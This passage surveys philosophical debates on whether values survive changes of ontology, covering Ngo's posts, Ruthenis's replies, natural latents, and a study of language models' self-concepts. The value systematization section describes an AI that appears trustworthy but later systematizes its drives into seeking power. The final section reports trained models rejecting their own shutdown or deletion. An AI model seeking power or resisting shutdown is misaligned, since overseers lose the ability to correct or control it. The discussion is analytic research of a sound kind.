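A later experiment challenges the premise itself. In the first experiment, a gamble's two outcomes were always equally likely, so the ratings could not show how much the probability of a win mattered. Bastien Blain and Rutledge (2020), in *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, separated the size of a reward from its probability. Their 75 participants could see how much each option would pay, but had to learn from experience how likely it was to pay. If a player has learned that an option pays 70% of the time,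 a win produces a probability error of 0.3 whatever the prize. But the reward prediction error is 3 if the prize is 10 (since the player expected 7 on average) and 30 if the prize is 100. Participants' happiness tracked the probability error and not the reward prediction error, both when the probabilities were stable and when they kept changing.

If Blain and Rutledge are right, Ngo's argument relies on the wrong kind of error, but the conflict between happiness and accurate beliefs could be restated using errors about probabilities. These errors also average zero for someone who estimates the probabilities correctly. Happiness would then conflict with already knowing how the world works, and people would get it from learning how the world works.

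Both experiments measured feelings over minutes in a game with small stakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes happiness as a state of mind from happiness as a life that goes well for the person living it, and even the state of mind can be long-term, such as satisfaction with one's life. An equation for moment-to-moment ratings doesn't show that life satisfaction or a life that goes well comes down to surprise. A commenter raised a similar objection with an everyday example, that favourite singers can make a listener very happy without surprising them at all.

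Another commenter asked what all this effective action was for, and suspected Ngo of assuming that future agents would give up everything good to replicate faster. Ngo denied this and added a clarification to the post. He wrote that if happiness and accuracy simply trade off against each other, people might reasonably sacrifice some accuracy. But he worries that the concept of happiness may not make much sense to someone who completely understands minds, as in the Buddhist view that happiness is an illusion.

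The commenter replied that happiness, unlike the Tooth Fairy, is a legitimate part of useful models of human beings at some level of abstraction. If future decision-makers switched to models that left it out, they would be going against the commenter's preferences about what should count as the commenter's preferences. This demand seems reasonable, but a model can be useful for predicting people while lumping together several things that a better model separates, and the experiments suggest that the concept of happiness may do this. If it does, someone who cares about happiness would have to decide how much they care about each part.

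### Discounting the future

Many people value benefits less the further off they are. Ngo argues that if people could reliably influence the distant future and wealth kept growing, any such discounting would look very strange, because it would mean giving up resources many orders of magnitude greater than those available now.

*Science-informed normativity* gives the example of two people who care only about their wealth, one of whom discounts the future at a rate one percentage point higher than the other. In a standard economic model, in which each doubling of spending is equally valuable, a person's wealth grows at the interest rate minus their discount rate. The more patient person therefore pulls ahead by about 1% a year, and is about 2.7 times as rich after a century (1.01¹⁰⁰) and about 21,000 times as rich after a millennium (1.01¹⁰⁰⁰). (Ngo's figures are twice as rich and 20,000 times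 richer.) The impatient person could dismiss the first gap, but Ngo thinks only a much more unreasonable person would dismiss the second.

Yet the impatient person has made no mistake by their own standards. Someone who discounts at the same rate every year never has reason to reverse an earlier plan, so nobody can exploit them by trading on their changes of mind. They wanted to spend the money early, and by the reasoning at the start of Ngo's post, we could just as well say they spent it as that they lost it. The factor of 21,000 shows that the preference is expensive, which may persuade people to drop it, but it doesn't show that the concept of discounting breaks down.

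Some discounting of the future would disappear with better knowledge. One commenter traced discount rates to things like inflation and the chance of a catastrophe, and a person who discounts for those reasons should stop when the risks go away. Another commenter claimed to care more about the near future simply because it is closer, regardless of how certain the effects are. Nothing that person could learn about the world would obviously count against this preference.

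Discounting could also die out without anyone changing their mind. Patient agents will eventually own nearly everything, and their values will shape what happens. The May essay points out that evolution may in this way take the place of persuasion, unless civilization becomes centralized enough for arguments to steer it instead. If it disappeared because patient agents won, that wouldn't show that discounting makes no sense.

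Ngo also discusses the values of AIs. He cites Shulman's suggestion that altruistic agents might behave like selfish ones for a very long time, spreading through the universe to gather resources and turning them into welfare only once further expansion brought little return. An AI could conceivably do this for millions of years, but Ngo thinks its mind would need a very specific and complicated structure to keep terminal values that had so little to do with its everyday actions.

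### Evolved proxies and four possible futures

The examples rest on a general argument about where human values come from. Evolution gave people innate drives, such as hunger and the desire for approval, which worked as proxies for passing on genes. People then learned heuristics for satisfying those drives, and their values are generalizations of the heuristics. Ngo accepts that someone can say "this began as a proxy, but now I value it for its own sake". But he argues that in practice heuristics tend to be limited and messy concepts, which are hard to keep caring about once you understand them deeply.

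Ngo's argument differs from the evolutionary debunking arguments that Dale and Saad discuss in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, which use the origins of our values to question whether we are justified in holding them. Ngo argues that the concepts evolution left us with are poorly made. This has to be judged separately for each concept, and a value's origin is only weak evidence for it. Evolution also gave us the concept of a solid object, which has held up well. One commenter suggested that some evolved values are proxies for things that make sense in any intelligent system, so that happiness stands for learning, and self-preservation for preserving what one has learned. But people may not want these successors, since a mind could learn quickly and be miserable throughout.

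Ngo adds that such values are especially hard to keep caring about at scale. The May essay gives the example of someone who ignores any probability below one in a million. This rule is harmless in everyday life, and it protects them from a stranger who promises an enormous reward at tiny odds. But if they come to believe in a multiverse where every possible outcome happens somewhere, in proportion to its probability, they are now ignoring what happens in a vast number of real places. Those places still make up less than a millionth of the multiverse, so the calculation hasn't changed. Believing in the multiverse makes the rule feel worse, which may well change people's values, but it gives them no new reason to think the rule was wrong.

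The post ends with four possible futures. In the most familiar one, some core notion of happiness or of a flourishing life is fundamental enough to survive even a very sophisticated understanding of minds. The reply about the Tooth Fairy and the translator's concern for her memories and plans both support this possibility, since each shows a value with a usable successor.

It could also turn out that none of our intuitive notions is fundamental, and that people decide to pursue them anyway. More intelligent minds would find such values incoherent. Ngo describes this as giving up some consistency to keep the values. His own remarks about spending make it hard to call that irrational, since people can spend money to remove the inconsistency if it bothers them.

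In the third future, people come to value creating as many similar minds as possible, because they see this as the best extrapolation of whatever their other values were proxies for. This is the strangest of the four futures, because it follows the chain of proxies back almost to what evolution selects for, which is making copies. People who use contraception already understand that sex evolved for reproduction and feel no pull to value reproduction instead, and it is hard to see why a deeper understanding would change their minds.

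Finally, people might mainly value very complex things that resist simplification, such as the survival and flourishing of humanity as distinct from that of any individual human. Asking whether an outcome was good for individuals would then be like asking whether someone's actions are good for their individual cells. The question might have a rough answer, but few would care about it. This is in tension with the general argument, in which messiness made a concept less likely to last. Here a concept lasts because nobody can reduce it to something simpler. Dai's problem about copied and merged minds would also apply to "humanity", since someone would have to decide which of them belonged to it.

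## Whether values change or only beliefs do (since July 2022)

Ngo's post assumes that a better ontology can undermine what people care about. Thane Ruthenis denied this in a comment. In Ruthenis's view, real values survive any ontology shift, and surviving may even be what makes something a value. When people came to think that humans are collections of atoms and not immortal souls, they still valued each other but redescribed what they valued.

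### The believer and the cake

Ruthenis considers someone who professes to value faith in God and then learns that God doesn't exist. If they value faith for its own sake, they will refuse to change their mind. If they value something that came with it, such as a sense of spiritual purpose, they will look for that directly. If they wanted an accurate picture of reality and honestly thought it included God, they will drop the belief and go on wanting accuracy. In each case their terminal values stay the same.

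Valuing God, as opposed to faith, works in a similar way. A child comes home looking forward to a cake his mother promised to bake, and finds that she was too busy. He still values cake, even though the world has less of it than he thought, and he could bake one himself. Likewise, former believers would still value God if God existed.

One commenter replied that the cake's value to the child doesn't depend on there being a cake, whereas God is supposed to make other things good by existing. Someone who gives to the poor because God commands it may lose their reason to give when they lose their faith. Ruthenis answered that values held on God's say-so are instrumental. But "instrumental" usually means valued as a means to something else, and the believer need not have valued giving that way. They may have thought that God's command made giving good in itself. So a terminal value can depend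 on a belief about what makes things good, and that belief can be false.

The next example was a robot that cares only about pleasure and pain, and learns that nobody in its universe has experiences or ever could. Ruthenis accepted that the universe would then be worthless to the robot. The commenter who raised the case conceded that the robot's values would stay consistent, since they would score every possible world at zero. But if every action has the same score, the robot's values survive without giving it any reason to choose one action over another. (A commenter called NickGabs, who doubts that physics can explain consciousness, expected to change their own values significantly if they came to think it could.)

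The same commenter argued that a believer cannot just subtract God from the world, because their concept of "world" already includes God. In the commenter's view, when a person loses faith, the religious agent dies and a different agent takes over the same person, one the first would never have accepted as its successor. Ruthenis suspected that religions encourage this belief to keep their hold on people, and thought that a person's terminal values guide how they rebuild everything else.

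Much of this dispute is about the word "value". Ruthenis uses it to mean the terminal goals that a complete model of a person's mind would reveal, whatever the person is pursuing now. To test this, a commenter imagined someone who discovers that all their actions have secretly served a terminal goal of ending the world, and who kills themselves to prevent it. Ruthenis held that this would be the wrong action for that person. Many people would say that the wish to save the world was the person's real value.

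Ruthenis also makes a factual prediction, that terminal values are the main predictor of what a former believer goes on to pursue. This would be false if the outcome depended mostly on which friends they had or which books they read next. Even if Ruthenis is right, Ngo can still ask how many of the things people now call values are values in this sense. If happiness didn't survive an ontology shift, Ruthenis would have to say that people had never really valued it, which wouldn't reassure anyone who cares about happiness today.

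Another commenter noted that people can refuse an ontology if accepting it would mean losing something they value. In *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology*, Ngo (2026) describes a milder case among machine-learning researchers. Some agreed that a concept from AI safety made sense but struggled to follow it through, partly because of what doing so would have meant for their identities and careers.

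### Extrapolating human values

One commenter took Ngo's argument as a reason to favour something like coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). This is Yudkowsky's proposal that a powerful AI should do what people would want if they knew more and had thought further, to the extent that their wishes would then agree. An AI with today's human values would be stuck with concepts that Ngo expects to fail, whereas CEV would allow those concepts to be revised. Dale and Saad give another reason not to stop at people's present preferences. They think humanity's moral record suggests that aligning AI with those preferences could as easily cause a catastrophe as prevent one.

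Someone objected that CEV assumes an objective moral reality, for which there is little evidence. Others replied that CEV only checks whether people's extrapolated values agree, and that it is designed to shut down gracefully if they don't. That answers the objection, but Ngo's argument raises a different problem. When a value has several reasonable translations, what people would want if they knew more may depend on the order in which they learn things.

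A supporter of CEV proposed to study this by simulating many isolated civilizations, each with an AI that extrapolates its people's values in its own way, and comparing the results. The supporter worried mainly about the ethics of what the simulated people would go through. The comparison could also show only that the results depend on the path the extrapolation takes, and someone would still have to choose between them.

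### Value systematization

Ngo's *Value systematization* (2023) describes how an agent might come to replace its values. The title is his term for learning to see one's old values as special cases of simpler, broader ones. He models this on science, where Newton's mechanics turned out to be a special case of general relativity. His clearest example is utilitarianism. Someone starts with ordinary moral intuitions, including that honesty matters for its own sake, and then comes to care mainly about maximizing welfare. They now value honesty only when it serves welfare, and start lying whenever that is useful.

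Ngo thinks agents trade off simplicity against *conservatism*, his word for preserving the values they already have. Utilitarians give up a lot of conservatism for simplicity. One commenter thought they give up far too much, and compared them to a physicist who explains the universe as an infinite jumble of random stuff. Which values count as simple depends on an agent's other concepts. "Doing what God wants" is a simple value for a believer but a bizarre one for an atheist. An ontology shift can therefore change which values an agent finds simple, even if all of them remain meaningful.

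Unlike the July post, which was mainly about human values, this one is mainly about AIs. Ngo expects an AI to pick up a mixture of values early in training. People would approve of some, such as obedience and honesty, but would sometimes reward others by mistake, such as stockpiling resources or merely appearing trustworthy. At first the AI would behave acceptably, because seizing power would conflict with many of these values. But it might later systematize curiosity, access to tools and stockpiling into "gaining power over the world", which would reduce the influence of the values people wanted it to have. This might not happen until the AI faced a new situation, just as a politician who has promised to govern well may not think seriously about what to do with power until after winning.

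Ngo admits that this is speculative and that some systematizations would be benign. Obedience and human morality might become "doing what the human would have wanted" in some idealized setting, which is close to CEV. He also expects early general AIs to be more conservative than people, because human brains, being smaller and learning from less data, need simplicity more. He is more hopeful here than in the July post, arguing that even a superintelligence would have concepts at many scales, so "maximizing human flourishing" might be nearly as simple for it as "maximizing power".

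### The agent with a perfect world-model

Ruthenis replied to this post too, and asked why any agent would bother. If you value three things for their own sake, and discover a simpler value that generates all three, you still care about the three. At most, you would use the simpler value as a shortcut. Ruthenis thought that what looks like systematization is mostly translation between levels of detail. If u gives the value of each detailed state, the value of a high-level state h is

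u′(h) = E[u | h]

which is the average of u over the detailed states that h could stand for. Suppose an agent cares only about whether its grandmother is happy, and scores this as 1 or 0. If she would be happy with probability 0.8 in a good economy and 0.6 in a bad one, the two economies are worth 0.8 and 0.6 to the agent. This is de Blanc's averaging again, but within a single world-model.

Ruthenis separated this process from an ontological crisis by imagining an agent that starts with a perfect world-model, so it never has to revise a concept. The agent loves two people, Alice and Bob. When it plans on a geopolitical scale, it may aim at a strong human economy, but everyone else's welfare remains a means to Alice's and Bob's. Ruthenis thought humans sometimes forget which value was the means, and so drift from loving particular people towards loving humanity.

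Ngo agreed about the perfect agent and accepted that forgetting probably explains part of what happens in people. But he argued that people's world-models are imperfect, and that new high-level concepts change the lower-level ones. Before Darwin, people had a rough idea that organisms were well fitted to their environments, mixed up with their religious beliefs. Evolutionary theory showed that the old idea was underspecified and didn't really make sense. Ngo thinks moral rules are similar. Someone who holds two conflicting rules has no defined way to decide between them until they systematize.

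Ruthenis called the Darwin case a small ontological crisis, and asked for an example of a value changing without any correction to the model of the thing valued. Ruthenis asked why someone who wants a particular gear to turn once a minute should want something different after learning what the whole machine does. Ngo answered that the gear will wear down, or have its atoms replaced, until it is unclear what counts as the same gear. The person might then come to value "the gear that moves the piston" instead, since that might be easier to define. Ruthenis thought that the person in this case would be learning what they had valued all along.

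By the end, Ngo and Ruthenis agreed on more than it seemed. Ruthenis claimed only that a value stays the same if its concept is accurate and it conflicts with no other value. In the July post, Ngo doubts whether concepts such as happiness and personal survival are accurate, so he could accept this claim and still be just as worried. They still disagreed about how strongly minds prefer simple and well-defined values. Ngo thinks most agents value simplicity strongly. Ruthenis doubted that this preference is strong in humans, and pointed out that it must have limits because the simplest values are no values at all. Another commenter asked why a conflict between values needs fixing, when people usually follow whichever value feels stronger at the time.

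### Concepts that many minds would share

A *natural abstraction* is a concept that many different minds would arrive at because the structure of the world favours it. Such concepts may be accurate enough to last. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), the AI researcher John Wentworth explains that if human concepts aren't natural abstractions, an AI that cared about "humans" would have its own alien concept of them, and might replace people with something that takes fewer resources and that we wouldn't call human. If they are, most human concepts can be translated faithfully into the AI's ontology, and its builders can at least hope to give it goals in those terms. Wentworth leans towards thinking they are, and gives Yudkowsky's view that they aren't a probability of about 10–20%.

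Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove when such a translation is guaranteed. They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observable things, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different hidden variables. Alice's variable Λ is a *natural latent* if it meets two conditions:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ)

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

Under the first condition, Λ explains everything that X₁ and X₂ have in common, so they are independent once you know Λ. Under the second, you can work out Λ from either of them alone. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is an example. You can work out the temperature from any chunk of the gas, and once you know it, the details of one chunk don't help you predict those of a distant one.

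If Λ is a natural latent, Alice can be sure that Bob's hidden variable determines it, as long as his variable also explains what X₁ and X₂ have in common. The temperature is part of what the two chunks have in common, so Bob's variable must contain it. Only natural latents come with this guarantee, because Bob could use X₁ itself as his hidden variable, so Alice's must be computable from X₁, and by the same reasoning from X₂. The theorem also holds approximately when the conditions hold approximately. The theorem would reassure the designers of de Blanc's temperature-keeper, since a new model of the gas should still contain the concept of temperature.

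But the guarantee holds only if the two agents make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, and an agent that improves its ontology usually changes some of its predictions. The theorem therefore helps most where the new theory reproduces the old one's results, as general relativity does for weak gravity. It also doesn't show that happiness is a natural latent. You can often tell that someone is happy from their face or their voice alone, which roughly meets the second condition. But tiredness also affects both, so happiness doesn't explain everything the face and voice have in common.

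In a reply to Wentworth, Yudkowsky expected an AI's concepts to match ours fairly well for things like electrons, but much less well for what he calls reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. For example, what counts as "easy to understand" depends on who is trying to understand it. He thinks human values are heavily reflective. Another commenter replied that an AI that predicts people would need a good representation of their values, because those values shape what they do. That seems right for an AI that deals with people a lot, but the commenter added that there is little reason to expect the AI to share those values. An atheist can understand what a believer means by pleasing God without wanting to please God. Similarly, future people could understand exactly what we mean by personal survival and not care about it.

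There is some evidence that concepts inside language models are stable. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) describes experiments in which a concept's internal representation changed with context, but the relations among its representations stayed consistent. The experiments did not test what the models valued.

### Can a goal keep up?

A value may lose its influence even if the agent can translate it. In *Ah Motiva 2* (November 2025), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen argues that human values are spread through the whole mind. A friendship, for example, consists partly of habits of attention, such as noticing your friend in a crowd. If someone deleted all your knowledge of your friend, it would be hard to see what was left of the friendship. It is therefore difficult to picture a person's values staying fixed while everything they know changes.

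Benson-Tilsen also discusses people who value parliamentary government and want a parliament to settle even questions that nobody has thought of yet. If a powerful new technology appears and the parliament cannot understand it, control passes to whoever can. Similarly, a value about how a mind should make decisions has to incorporate new ways of thinking, or other values will take over. The parliament can lose control even if it stays well defined, a danger that Ngo's argument about messy concepts leaves out. Incorporating new ways of thinking seems less important for a taste for blueberries, which doesn't have to govern anything.

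An essay on LessWrong, *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, applies a similar idea to AIs competing with each other. It draws on *The Obliqueness Thesis*, in which Jessica Taylor points out that the orthogonality thesis allows some combinations of intelligence and goal to be far more likely than others. The essay argues that an AI that wants paperclips has to keep translating between physics and a human-scale idea of bent wire. Rivals that value intelligence for its own sake avoid this work, so selection should favour them. But a capable AI needs human-scale concepts anyway, to deal with factories and people, so the extra work may be small. One commenter questioned whether selection favours intelligence so reliably, since ants do well with little of it.

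A commenter on the essay remarked that physics students don't change their taste in art or stop having sex after a course in quantum mechanics. Others replied that losing faith in God can change a person's goals, and that changes in what people mean by "I" seem more likely to do so than changes in what they think solid objects are. As with the believers Dai discussed, how much a belief changes seems to matter less than how much the person's values depend on it.

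The essay's author objected that one course doesn't make a student vastly more intelligent. The commenter answered that the gain in intelligence would then be changing the goals, and the ontology shift might play no part. This distinction matters for any experiment, because a more capable AI usually differs from its predecessor in much more than its concepts.

### Changing what "I" refers to

In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) changed language models' concept of self and measured what the models then protected. They trained five open-weight models to use "I" for one of five things: the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), the running process, the model family, its goal or its preferences. For each meaning, they used 1,200 short dialogues that defined the self and specified when it would end. They filtered out anything that stated or implied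 a preference, so no dialogue taught a model that ending would be bad.

The researchers then had the models respond to proposals to end one of the five things while keeping the rest. In another scenario, the models ranked which things to carry over to a new deployment. The figures are changes from the untrained models, in percentage points, averaged over the five models:

| "I" refers to | Rejects ending it | Ranks it first to keep |
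|---|---|---|
| Weights | +45 | +74 |
| Running process | +52 | +45 |
| Model family | +27 | +55 |
| Goal | +8 | +46 |
| Preferences | +24 | +4 |

The ranking used saved context to represent the running process and an archive of earlier versions to represent the family. Rejections fell in 14 of 20 comparisons when the proposal was to end something other than the trained "I", so the models did not become more protective in general.

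Another scenario resembles Ngo's example of copied minds. The researchers proposed to shut down a deployment, delete its weights and hand its work to an identical deployment elsewhere. Untrained models approved in 47% of responses, and models that identified with their weights approved in 74%. When the replacement was an unrelated model, the second group's approval dropped to 18%. These models mostly accepted deletion if the same weights continued somewhere, much as someone persuaded by Parfit might accept the deletion of a copy.

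Hao and Ho's result shows that changing one of a model's concepts can change what it protects, even when its training includes no new preferences. It doesn't settle the dispute between Ruthenis and the other commenters, because the data fit both interpretations. Ruthenis could say that the models valued their own continuation all along and only changed their beliefs about what they were. Someone else could say that a model has a new value if it now defends its weights and didn't before.

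The models also answered multiple-choice questions about imagined proposals, and their answers may not predict what they would do if they could act. Their new concept of "I" was no better than the old one, because the researchers assigned it to them. A direct test of Ngo's question would give a model a more accurate understanding of something it already valued, then check whether the model still valued that thing.
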